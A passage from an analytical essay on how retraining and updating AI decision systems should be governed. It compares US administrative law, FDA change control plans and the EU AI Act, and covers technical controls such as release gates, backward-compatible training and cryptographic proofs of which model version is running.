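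An agency can also choose its measurements to suit itself. Engstrom and Ho recall Sunnyvale, California, which became famous in the 1990s for measuring its own performance. When its performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that didn't help, it gave up the overall measure. If agencies can revise their limits as easily as their models, the limits won't constrain them much. A change to a limit should need at least as much notice as the updates the old limit would have caught.

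### Would notice freeze useful systems?

Full notice and comment for every update would be unworkable. Caputo notes that the government recently took three years to change one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles, and had to process 700,000 comments. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. If agencies retrained just those systems every three months, they would have to put 1,780 updates a year through the procedure.

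Engstrom also points out that an agency can change a legislative rule only by making another one. If a model is itself a legislative rule, each new version needs another round of comments, however small the change. Agencies would then have a reason to keep outdated models in use.

Delay can also hurt the people the procedure is meant to protect. Suppose version 2 had lowered the review rate for irregular earners from 40% to 25%. A six-month wait for comments would have caused 300 extra reviews a month, or 1,800 in all.

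These are good arguments against treating every update as a rule, but they are much weaker against Caputo's proposal. The agency would log most updates and publish a short notice only for material ones, which it could do on the day of release or shortly before. This wouldn't fully replace rulemaking, because the public would lose the chance to influence the decision, but people would still learn what had changed and whom to ask about it.

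Some changes justify the extra time that public comment takes. Engstrom and Ho would use notice and comment more readily when a tool displaces human discretion or has large effects on who gets what. They think the public could be especially useful in choosing a threshold, because that means weighing needless reviews against missed errors. They would use it less for enforcement, where publishing the details could help people evade detection. A benefits agency can reasonably make this argument for keeping a fraud model's exact inputs secret, but it is much less convincing for group review rates, because a fruit picker who learns that the agency reviews 40% of irregular earners can't easily switch to a regular income.

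### Human officials change too

Caseworkers also become stricter or more lenient over time without anyone publishing a notice, so it may seem unfair to demand more from software. Engstrom warns that rules that apply only to automated systems could produce "the worst of all worlds", in which agencies avoid useful tools and keep relying on human judgement that is no easier to inspect.

*Machine Rulemaking* gives two reasons to treat models differently from officials. Officials know that a manager or an appeal judge may ask them to explain a decision. Strandburg similarly sees this duty to give reasons as a response to the fact that human decision makers can be biased and inscrutable. Officials also understand what a benefits programme is for. A model might start to delay every claim from people called Daniel, whereas a conscientious caseworker would realise that something had gone wrong. But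 *Machine Rulemaking* also notes that people have biases, which a model may preserve if it learns from their decisions.

The stronger reasons concern how the changes happen. A hundred caseworkers are unlikely to change their minds in the same direction at the same time, but a new model applies to all 10,000 claims from the day of its release. The agency can also measure a new model's effect in advance by running 500 old claims through both versions, which takes minutes, but it can't send those claims back to last year's caseworkers. Asking for more information about models is reasonable partly because that information is so much easier to get.

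The law also sometimes takes account of changes in human decisions. In the asylum case that Judge Hellerstein cited, the officials' pattern of decisions was evidence of a new policy. In the 1970s SSA began using a chart, based on facts such as age and past employment, in place of some case-by-case judgements about whether disabled people could work. The agency put the chart through notice and comment, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). The chart was public, so claimants could see when SSA changed it. Retraining a model can make decisions just as uniform without giving claimants anything to read.

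### What US law requires now

Caputo's and Talbert's tests are proposals, so a court classifying a retraining today would use the existing categories. If the new model bound staff and substantially changed people's rights, the court might call it a legislative rule, as in *McLouth Steel*. If it only ranked cases for attention, the court might call it procedural. Other law can also require officials to notify the people affected. Engstrom and Ho cite *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), in which a federal appeals court found that officials had given inadequate notice after changing a statistical method of calculating budgets.

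Caputo argues that the material-change test is consistent with *Mortgage Bankers*, which forbids courts to demand more procedure than the Act requires when an agency changes an interpretive rule. On this view, a model change that materially alters the standard the agency applies has in fact amended the agency's rule, so the Act's existing process for amendments should apply.

For a legislative rule, that process is full notice and comment, so the lighter notice Caputo describes isn't enough if version 2 amends such a rule. If version 2 doesn't amend one, *Mortgage Bankers* suggests that a court can't require even the lighter notice. Congress would have to require it, or agencies would have to give it voluntarily.

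It is also unclear which existing rule the switch to version 2 would amend. The regulation still refers to claims "likely to be erroneous", and version 1 never went through notice and comment. The agency could say that both versions interpret the same regulation, and *Mortgage Bankers* lets it replace one interpretation with another without notice and comment. Caputo's argument would be much stronger if the agency had described version 1 precisely in a published rule and version 2 no longer matched the description. But an agency can easily avoid this by describing its model vaguely, as SSA did with its fast-track model.

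Even if a court agreed that version 2 had amended a rule, a federal benefits agency would not have to go through notice and comment unless another statute required it, because section 553(a)(2) exempts benefits. Caputo's main example, a disability benefits model, falls in this category.

*Machine Rulemaking* suggests that if a model has changed since an agency adopted it by rule, anyone interested could petition the agency to repeal the rule, and ask a court to review a refusal. Courts are extremely deferential in such cases, so the petition might succeed only when the model had plainly gone wrong. The benefits exemption also removes the right to petition. An irregular earner could then rely only on the separate duty to publish general policies, if version 2 counts as one, and on review for arbitrariness, if the case reached a court.

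## How do medical-device law and the EU AI Act treat systems that change after approval?

US administrative law was not developed to handle software updates, but some product regulators have rules specifically for them. FDA's rules for medical devices and the European Union's AI Act both let a system's maker describe a range of changes in advance. The maker can then update the system within that range and needs a new assessment only for changes outside it.

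The benefits model isn't a medical device, so the FDA would have no authority over it. But the FDA's procedure is more detailed than the European one, and at least one company has used it to update a product.

### Predetermined change control plans

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A maker that wants to change the device significantly usually has to apply again. A company that retrains its model every few months might need several applications a year.

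In 2019 FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan to avoid this. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker submits a plan with its application for the device. If FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without applying again, as long as the device remains safe and effective and keeps its intended use.

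The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends that a plan have three parts. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, it also includes a decision flowchart and example scenarios. FDA's December 2024 edition has the same three parts and sets out what the maker should do in each:

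- In the description of modifications, the maker lists a limited number of specific changes and the reason for each. It states how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will happen automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- In the modification protocol, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It chooses the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails and the maker can't resolve the problem, it records the failure and does not release that version.
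- In the impact assessment, the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and the cumulative effect of all of them.

One of FDA's examples is intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original version detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of up to 3 percentage points. The maker can release a new version if it causes significantly fewer false alarms and a statistical test rules out a detection rate below 87%.

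FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the one before it. The comparison with the original stops small losses from adding up unnoticed, as does Ferrario and Hatherley's fixed baseline.

FDA then supposes that a retrained model detects emergencies as well as before and can also predict them, which the maker wants to advertise. The maker needs a new application because the plan didn't include this change or a method for testing predictions. An update can therefore fall outside the plan even if it makes nothing worse.

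### Version control and notice

FDA's authorisation letter for the device cites the plan by title and version number, so both sides know which text applies. A maker that wants to change the plan generally has to apply again. If the maker departs from the plan, FDA can seize the device or seek a court injunction. Another company that cites the device as a precedent for its own product has to use the version FDA originally cleared, not one later updated under the plan. This prevents a series of updates from quietly lowering the standard for other products.

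FDA recommends that makers use the label to tell users that the device has a plan for changes and that updates may affect its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should describe the change and the device's current performance. Public summaries should list the planned changes and explain how users will hear about them, though the maker can leave out trade secrets.

These notices are mainly for doctors and hospitals. But FDA also suggests, without requiring it, that makers consider whether to rerun earlier patients' data through a new version and whether to tell people if their results differ in a clinically meaningful way. In the benefits example, this would mean contacting past claimants whose results would change under version 2. Notice and comment doesn't normally provide for this.

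### An update to a lung diagnosis tool

Fibresolve is a program that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious lung disease. Version 1 used only the scan. The maker developed version 2 under a plan that FDA had authorised with the device. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease (*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, 2026).

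Version 1 found 34 of the 83 and version 2 found 37. False positives fell from 29 to 26, so each version flagged 63 people. The versions disagreed about 10 patients, so version 2 flagged 5 people that version 1 had not and stopped flagging 5 others. The figures imply that 8 of these changes were corrections and 2 were harmful flips. As in the benefits example, the overall rate stayed the same while individual results changed. Here, though, the researchers could check the changes against a diagnosis, which surgical tissue supported for almost all the patients.

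The plan required a statistical test to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points or more in either the share of sick patients the program found or the share of other patients it correctly cleared. Version 2 passed easily, but with enough patients in the test, a version that found 5 fewer of every 100 sick patients could also have passed. The maker had to defend the 10-point margin to FDA before anyone knew which patients it might affect.

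For 29 patients without a lung-capacity measurement, the program fell back to version 1. This is a sensible way to avoid the problem in Siddappa and colleagues' simulation, where patients without laboratory results dropped off the alert list. Only 8 of the 29 had the disease, which is too few to show how well the fallback works.

Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve. The cases also date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison is better evidence of how the versions differ than of how either would perform on patients today.

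### How many makers use these plans?

Few of the AI-enabled devices that FDA authorises have a predetermined change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) reports that an earlier study of devices authorised in 2024 also found little use of plans and large differences in how much makers disclosed.

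Of the 43 plans, 74% described how the maker would notify users and 72% included an impact assessment. Among the plans that described notification, 70% listed changes to the label or instructions, 33% messages in the device's interface, and only 30% writing to users directly. A doctor who read the instructions two years ago might easily miss a new paragraph.

Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and conclude that there must be barriers nobody has identified yet. Some makers may also not intend to retrain their models, and so don't need a plan. The study counted only plans, so it doesn't establish how often makers update their devices or whether users notice.

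### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. Some are products such as medical devices, or safety parts of such products. Others are systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that develops it, must complete a conformity assessment. This checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

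An outside body usually takes part in assessing medical devices. But under Article 43(2) of the AI Act, providers of most Annex III systems, including those for hiring and benefits, assess their own systems. The range of permitted changes may therefore have no regulator's approval.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), notes that under the EU product-safety guidance behind this concept, the provider does not need to repeat tests on parts the change doesn't affect.

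Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment. The original provider must supply the information and technical access the customer needs to meet those duties.

Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that keep learning after they reach the market. A change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. This is the European counterpart of the FDA's plan, but Khan and Saeed point out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of the change must be.

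Article 15(4) adds a duty to control feedback loops. Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system later uses, and must address any loops that remain. The provision is meant for problems like the earlier example of inspections in two districts. But a locked model that someone retrains once a year can produce the same loop, and a provider could argue that such a model doesn't "continue to learn".

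None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the same postponed dates.

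The European Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, but in June 2026 CERRE described them as forthcoming. In September, Khan and Saeed wrote that it was still unsettled when an update needs a new assessment.

### A hiring system with five possible changes

In an example from a CERRE paper, a retailer buys a system that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The paper gives a fairly firm answer for one change to the system and leaves four variants open, so most of the answers in this table are interpretations of the Act's definition.

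| Change | Who makes it | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking current staff for promotion, with attendance data and video analysis | Retailer | Probably, unless the vendor planned for it |
| Ranking applicants for every job in the company | Retailer | Arguably, because the vendor assessed it only for entry-level jobs |
| Retraining on the last 12 months of applications | Retailer | Depends on the planned range and the effect on different groups |
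| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off | Retailer | Probably not, if the vendor tested those settings |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | Depends on whether the vendor foresaw the replacement |

The retailer's HR department might change the weights in a settings menu without realising this could have legal consequences. If the new settings go beyond what the vendor assessed and affect compliance, the retailer could become the system's provider. When the vendor replaces the model, applicants may get different results even though the retailer has changed nothing. According to CERRE, the Act contains little guidance on how companies in a supply chain should notify each other of such changes.

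The retraining variant is closest to the benefits example. Suppose retraining lowers the share of applicants over 50 that the system shortlists from 20% to 15%, while overall accuracy stays the same. If the vendor's documentation allows each age group's rate to move by at most 3 points, the 5-point drop is outside the range. If the documentation only requires overall accuracy of at least 85%, the vendor can argue that the change is inside it. Older applicants lose the same number of interviews in both cases, so the result of the legal test depends heavily on what the vendor wrote beforehand.

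The CERRE paper describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for providers, since a broad one takes more work at the start but means fewer assessments later. It argues that routine updates should stay outside the rules on substantial modification, so that companies don't avoid improving their systems. Several CERRE members, including Microsoft, Apple and Booking.com, gave support or input to the paper's series, although the author takes sole responsibility for the paper.

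Khan and Saeed prefer a stricter interpretation for medical AI, under which retraining is a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. This would protect patients better against vague plans. But it goes too far if it covers changes that the provider properly foresaw and tested for, because the Act's definition excludes foreseen changes. A workable compromise would accept planned changes only if the provider gave measurable limits for them, including limits for particular groups.

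Even under narrow limits, small updates may add up to a large change. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though it adds that the cost would have to be weighed against the benefit. FDA already recommends comparing each version with the original, which seems a cheaper way to get much of the same protection.

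### Systems with no baseline, and live trials

These rules depend on having an assessed version to compare the changed system with. A general-purpose assistant usually has none, because its supplier never assessed it for a high-risk use. If HR staff use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates, CERRE finds it unclear whether the company has turned it into a high-risk system. If the company hasn't, an update that makes the assistant's summaries less favourable to some applicants can't be a substantial modification under the Act.

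A company might run a live trial of a new version of a system by using it on a tenth of its job applicants and comparing the results with the old version's. Even if the company calls this research, the people in the trial are real applicants. Article 60 of the Act lets companies test high-risk systems in real conditions, but requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. Applicants may therefore get more say over an experimental version than over the same version after its release.

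### A permitted update that changes other systems

CERRE's hospital example involves four AI systems from different vendors. System A rates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that rating to suggest how much anaesthetic to give. System C monitors patients after the operation and raises an alarm more readily for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

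A's vendor retrains its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, as its plan allows, and A becomes more accurate for elderly people. Suppose A used to rate 300 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates 240 that way. B will be less cautious with the 60 who are no longer rated high-risk, and C will need stronger signs of trouble before it raises an alarm for them. C's vendor tested its settings on the old ratings, so some of these patients may get help later than they should, even though A's new ratings are better.

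A's update probably isn't a substantial modification, because the vendor planned it, and nobody modified B, C or D. Yet the effective decision rule for alarms and beds has changed. The same kind of change happened when the tax office rescaled its ratings of employers and the benefits agency kept its old cut-off.

FDA partly addresses this problem in its guidance. It asks makers to assess how an update affects other functions of the same product, and to consider testing it together with other equipment that uses its output. But A's vendor may not know how the hospital has connected the four systems, so the hospital is in the best position to test them together. It can do this by running past patients' data through the whole chain before it accepts the update.

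### Do these regimes do the work of announced rulemaking?

The five functions of announced rulemaking give a way to compare both regimes with administrative law.

| Function | FDA's plans | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Public summaries and notices to users, but rarely to patients | People must learn that a listed system helps decide about them, not that it has changed |
| Reasons | The maker justifies each planned change to FDA, and the public sees a summary | The provider keeps documentation for the authorities, and some people can ask for an explanation of their own decision |
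| Participation | No comment period on individual plans | No comment period on the range of changes |
| Attribution | The maker carries out the plan and FDA authorises it | The provider is responsible, or whoever substantially modifies the system |
| Record | Test results and a numbered plan | Technical documentation, logs and monitoring data |

Under both regimes, if an update goes wrong, an investigator can find out who made it, which tests it had to pass and whether it passed them. US agencies that retrain a benefits model often have no duty to keep comparable records.

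But a record of who approved a range doesn't always explain a particular result. Approving a range can be an accountable choice only if its limits cover the effects that matter to people. Suppose the benefits agency's plan allowed quarterly retraining as long as accuracy didn't fall and the overall review rate stayed between 19% and 21%. Version 2 would be within the range, but nobody would have chosen its extra reviews of irregular earners. If the plan also limited changes in each group's review rate to 5 points, the agency would have to stop and ask for a decision.

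The maker drafts the limits on how a system may change after approval, and the people those limits affect rarely get a chance to object. The FDA negotiates the plan with the maker and may ask for revisions, but a patient who cares more about missed emergencies than false alarms has no formal role in that discussion. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring system can usually set the range of allowed changes by itself.

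### Does safety approval need public participation?

A defender of these regimes could reply that safety approval was never meant to serve as rulemaking. FDA has to decide whether a device is safe and effective, which is largely a question of fact. Doctors can often establish later whether a patient had pulmonary fibrosis, and public comments wouldn't make that diagnosis more accurate. A comment period for each plan could also delay an update that would help patients.

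FDA has also consulted the public about its general approach. It took comments on the 2019 proposal and on its draft guidance, and in 2020 it asked a patient advisory committee about AI devices. It may be reasonable to involve the public in setting the general rules and leave individual plans to experts.

This reply is fairly convincing for many medical updates, such as making a program compatible with a new phone camera. It is weaker when a plan trades one kind of harm for another. In the alarm example, someone has to decide how many extra missed emergencies to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. Evidence can inform that decision, but patients and nurses might reasonably choose a different margin than the maker would.

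The reply is weakest for the AI Act's rules on hiring and public benefits. The Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so its supporters can't defend it only as a product-safety law. A test can establish how many claims from irregular earners contain errors, but not how many honest seasonal workers should have to go through a review for the agency to find those errors.

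A public body that complies with the AI Act must still meet its duties under national administrative law. Even if a vendor's documentation shows that the vendor can supply version 2 of a system without a new conformity assessment, the agency must still decide whether to use that version on claimants and whether national law requires it to tell them.

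## Which technical controls keep updates within the authorised rule?

The agency can decide whether to use version 2 on claimants only if that version is held back until the agency decides. Engineers can build this hold into the release process. They can also train new versions to stay close to old ones, fix some choices so that learning can't change them, prove which version is running, keep a random sample of cases away from the model, and restore an earlier version when something goes wrong. These controls stop different failures, so an agency would probably need several.

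### Release gates

A release gate is a set of tests that a new version must pass before it is used to decide any cases. One useful test is a shadow deployment, which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes as logging a new version's outputs on live traffic without using them. In the benefits example, version 1 would keep selecting claims for review for another month while version 2 scored the same 10,000 claims in the background. The agency would then compare the results with limits it had written down beforehand. Suppose, as before, that version 2 is one percentage point more accurate.

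| Measurement | Limit set in advance | Version 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall review rate | Between 19% and 21% | 20% | Pass |
| Accuracy | No lower than version 1 | 1 point higher | Pass |
| Churn | At most 5% | 12% | Fail |
| Review rate, irregular earners | Changes by at most 5 points | Up 15 points | Fail |
| Review rate, everyone else | Changes by at most 5 points | Down 3.75 points | Pass |

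Version 2 fails two tests, so version 1 stays in use. Someone with authority over review policy can still release version 2 and record the reasons, which would make the increase an accountable choice.

A shadow deployment can find problems that tests on stored cases miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested updates to embodied agents, AI systems that act through a robot or similar body. Isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults, and the other 40% appeared only in shadow deployment. At a benefits agency, a shadow deployment would also use answers to the current claim form, which may be missing from older stored claims.

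Some organisations add a canary release, in which the new version handles a small share of live cases before it gets the rest. *Harbormaster* (2026) describes a system for detecting unusual activity at sea. A new model must pass a test on held-out data, a shadow comparison and a canary release, and a failure at any step stops it. The model must also meet every threshold, so high accuracy can't compensate for unreliable probabilities. The published results come from synthetic drills. A canary release suits a benefits agency less well, because some claimants would face reviews under a version that the agency hadn't yet decided to adopt.

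The gate uses extra computing and, here, adds a month's delay to an update that may be an improvement. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), which studies a gate for software that detects network intrusions, also notes that the organisation pays for the retraining even if the gate blocks the result.

### Testing accuracy at the gate

Engineers often train many candidate models and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, so its score is partly luck. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) found that when an organisation accepts every candidate that beats the current model's validation score, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates perform the same or worse on new data, depending on the collection of tasks. When the apparent gain was half a percentage point or less, the figure was 38% to 64%. An agency that retrained for such a small gain could change the outcome of 1,200 claims a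 month without the model performing any better on new claims.

Sunaryono's gate splits the data into three parts, chooses a candidate using two of them and tests it on the third, repeating this until each part has been used once for testing. It accepts the update only if a conservative estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less, although such a strict gate will presumably also reject some real improvements.

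The agency also needs to know which claims contain errors, which takes caseworkers time to check. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces this work by running both versions on live cases and checking only those where they disagree. If both versions give a claim the same output, they are both right or both wrong, so the claim can't affect the difference in their accuracy. In tests that replayed past data, the method needed a median of 327 checks, compared with 2,906 when cases were chosen at random.

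If the two versions rarely disagree, the agency can use Balachandran's method to approve an update without checking any cases, because accuracy can't fall by more than the share of cases on which the versions disagree. With a tolerance of one percentage point, an update that changed 90 claims a month would pass. It would pass even if all 90 came from the 100 families with a disabled child, unless the agency also tested that group separately.

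Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, study gates with a limit for each group. They warn against releasing a version merely because a test has found no significant harm. Let D be the measured change in a group's score, SE its standard error and ε the largest fall the agency will tolerate. Two rules look similar:

- No detected harm: release if D + 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε
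- Proven non-inferiority: release if D − 1.645 × SE ≥ −ε

A no-detected-harm gate releases an update unless the data show a fall larger than the tolerance, so noisier data make it easier to pass. A non-inferiority gate releases an update only if the data show that any fall is within the tolerance. Suppose the true fall is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10. The first gate releases the harmful version 56% of the time, and the second less than 0.1% of the time. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations with 32 groups, a no-detected-harm gate released a harmful version in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority gate.

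The second rule is safer, but it can reject every update when groups are small. In a test on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues had only 35 to 37 examples of each digit for certification, and the gate rejected every candidate, including some that were more accurate on average. A benefits agency would have the same problem with a local office that receives 20 claims a month from irregular earners. Even if version 2 sent none of them to a new review, the true share of new reviews could be as high as 14%. To rule out more than 5%, the office would need 59 claims without a single new review, about three months' worth.

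Gates also don't detect changes in groups that nobody thought to list, or in how caseworkers respond to flags. Each release can change by the full tolerance, and these changes can add up, so the agency should compare each candidate with the last version it announced.

### Training new versions to stay close to old ones

A gate can only accept or reject a finished model. Engineers can reduce the number of rejections by including the old version in the training objective. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, add a penalty for new mistakes:

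L_c = L + λ × D, where D = 1[h₁(x) = y] × L

L is the ordinary loss, which measures how wrong the new model is about a case. The bracket is 1 if the old model h₁ gave the right answer y, and 0 otherwise. λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λ is 3, a mistake on a case the old model got right adds four times as much to the total loss as the same mistake on a case the old model got wrong.

Without the penalty, the new model may get many cases wrong that the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 cases and a second on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit and deaths in hospital. The second model was better overall in every test, but in one test on hospital deaths it correctly classified only 40% of the patients whom the first had classified correctly.

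New mistakes also mislead the people who use the system. In an online game, workers had to decide when to trust a program that was right 80% of the time. An update raised its accuracy to 85% but moved the mistakes to different cases, and the workers then did worse than they would have without the update. The game was artificial, so it's unclear how large the effect would be among experienced caseworkers.

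As Bansal and colleagues increased λ, the new model at first became more consistent with the old one and lost little accuracy. Beyond a certain point, it lost accuracy much faster.

A related method, distillation, trains the new model partly on the old model's predictions. Adam and colleagues give the objective as

(1 − α) × (loss against the true answers) + α × (loss against the old model's predictions)

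and report that earlier work found this equivalent to minimising the ordinary loss subject to a limit on churn. With α = 0 the old model has no influence, and with α = 1 the new model only copies it.

Later methods have been tested mainly on images. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) retrained image classifiers to recognise additional categories, combining distillation with an adjustment that protects the boundaries between the old categories. In *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) choose which stored answers to replace, without changing the training. They combine the predictions of all versions so far, and in their most cautious setting they replace an answer only if the new one is more than ten times as likely to be right. The old answer therefore stays if the new one has an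 80% chance of being right and the old one 20%, but is replaced if the chances are 95% and 5%.

| Test | Ordinary updating | Updating that favours old answers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, new categories added | 14.0% harmful flips, 60.9% accuracy | 9.3% harmful flips, 61.5% accuracy |
| ImageNet images, new categories added | 9.2% harmful flips, 67.1% accuracy | 6.1% harmful flips, 67.2% accuracy |
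| ImageNet images, 16 successive updates | 24,214 harmful flips, 79.2% accuracy | 2,112 harmful flips, 77.0% accuracy |

The first two rows are from Ricci and colleagues, whose method reduced harmful flips without lowering accuracy. Träuble and colleagues' rule, in the last row, prevented more than 90% of the harmful flips but lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Their rule would suit a stored risk rating for each continuing claimant better than new claims, which have no earlier answer to keep.

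These methods can also preserve the old version's errors. Suppose 30% of claims from a certain kind of employer contain errors, but version 1 scores them at 15%, below the 20% threshold for review. With distillation, the best-fitting new score is (1 − α) × 30% + α × 15%. If α is 0.5, the score is 22.5% and the claims go to review. If α is 0.8, the score is 18% and the claims still don't go to review, however much new data the agency collects.

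Old discrimination can survive in the same way. If engineers had removed nationality from the Dutch childcare model and then distilled a new version from the old one, they would have trained it to approximate the old scores from the remaining inputs. Bansal and colleagues' penalty avoids some of this because it preserves only the old model's correct answers. But a benefits agency learns which answers were correct mostly from the claims the old model flagged for review.

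Two other methods don't force the new model to imitate the old one. Adam and colleagues keep both versions and, in the simplest variant, use whichever prediction has the higher confidence. This can't cause more harmful flips than using the new version alone, and it doesn't reduce accuracy if both versions' probabilities are reliable. But the agency has to run both versions, and a caseworker must find out which one made a decision before explaining it.

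Prastalo and Jablonka instead reduce the churn that comes from chance. They train five models on different random resamples of the data and average the predictions, a method called bagging. In their chemistry tests, this cut churn between retrainings by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy, but it took five times the computing. For a small benefits model, this may be the best trade-off. Bagging reduces arbitrary changes but still lets the model adapt to real changes in the data, so it wouldn't prevent a real but unauthorised shift towards irregular earners.

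### Constraints that learning can't override

Some parts of a policy shouldn't depend on the data. An agency can enforce them with constraints that apply to every version of the system.

The simplest constraint is to leave out an input. If the model never receives an applicant's nationality, retraining can't give nationality a weight. But other inputs, such as language or country of birth, may stand in for it.

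Engineers can also constrain a model so that a change in an input can move the score in only one direction. In the Catalan prison tool, for example, progress in rehabilitation can't raise a person's risk score. A benefits agency might require that sending an extra document never increases a claimant's chance of review. An auditor can test this by adding a document to stored claims and checking that no score rises. The constraint applies only when everything else stays the same, so a claimant's score can still rise if the extra document reveals a second job.

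A rule layer is ordinary software that checks the model's output before it takes effect. If the agency capped the review rate for irregular earners at 30%, version 2 would send 600 of them to review instead of 800. If the agency still carried out 2,000 reviews, the remaining 200 would go to other claimants, whose review rate would rise to 17.5%. Anyone can read the cap, and retraining can't change it. In Fibresolve, the lung diagnosis tool, a similar rule sends patients without a lung-capacity measurement to version 1.

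These constraints take little computation, though they may reduce accuracy if the data conflict with them. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin, 2025) proposes a more general method. It calculates a region of parameter values in which every model provably meets a written specification, such as a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks. If an update falls outside the region, the software moves the parameters back inside. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update. In tests, the method preserved models' earlier abilities at least as well as existing methods.

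All these methods depend on somebody foreseeing the problem. Version 2 could comply with a ban on using nationality, a rule about extra documents and a minimum accuracy requirement, and still raise reviews of irregular earners to 40%.

### Proof of which version is running

A gate gives no protection if someone can replace the model after it passes. A digital signature makes this harder. Software computes a digest, a short string that changes if anyone alters the model file, and an authorised official signs the digest with a secret key. The server refuses to load a file without a valid signature. This takes almost no extra resources, but people outside the agency have to trust that the server checks the signature.

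Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. Before it decides any claims, the agency publishes a commitment, a number computed from the model and a secret random value. The number doesn't reveal the model, but the agency can't later find a different model that matches it. For each claim, the agency can give the claimant a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the result. The proof doesn't disclose how the model works. Kroll and colleagues proposed a protocol of this kind to give courts and legislatures evidence about automated decisions. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes using it to build audit logs that anyone can verify. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) apply the same idea to economic mechanisms, so that someone can commit to a hidden set of rules and prove that they followed it.

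If the agency committed to version 1 in January and secretly switched to version 2 in June, it could no longer produce valid proofs for the January commitment. Claimants would learn that the model had changed, but not how it had changed.

Researchers have since built such proofs for language models, but they take a lot of computing time. *zkComposer* (2026) measured one system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. Generating a response took 0.095 seconds and proving it took 147.7 seconds, more than 1,500 times as long. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that another system, zkLLM, takes 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B, a fairly small language model, and 2.36 seconds to check it. At that rate, the agency would need about nine days of computing each month to prove the labels on 2,000 claimants' letters. Proving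 a random sample of 100 would take about 11 hours.

The same paper presents a faster protocol, which produces and checks a proof in milliseconds. It reveals the values along a path through the network instead of proving the whole calculation, and its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 0.18. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can share the work, and checks that the weights match the model the supplier announced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the outcome of training. In benchmarks on synthetic inputs, its proofs took 41 to 59 seconds to make and less than half a second to check.

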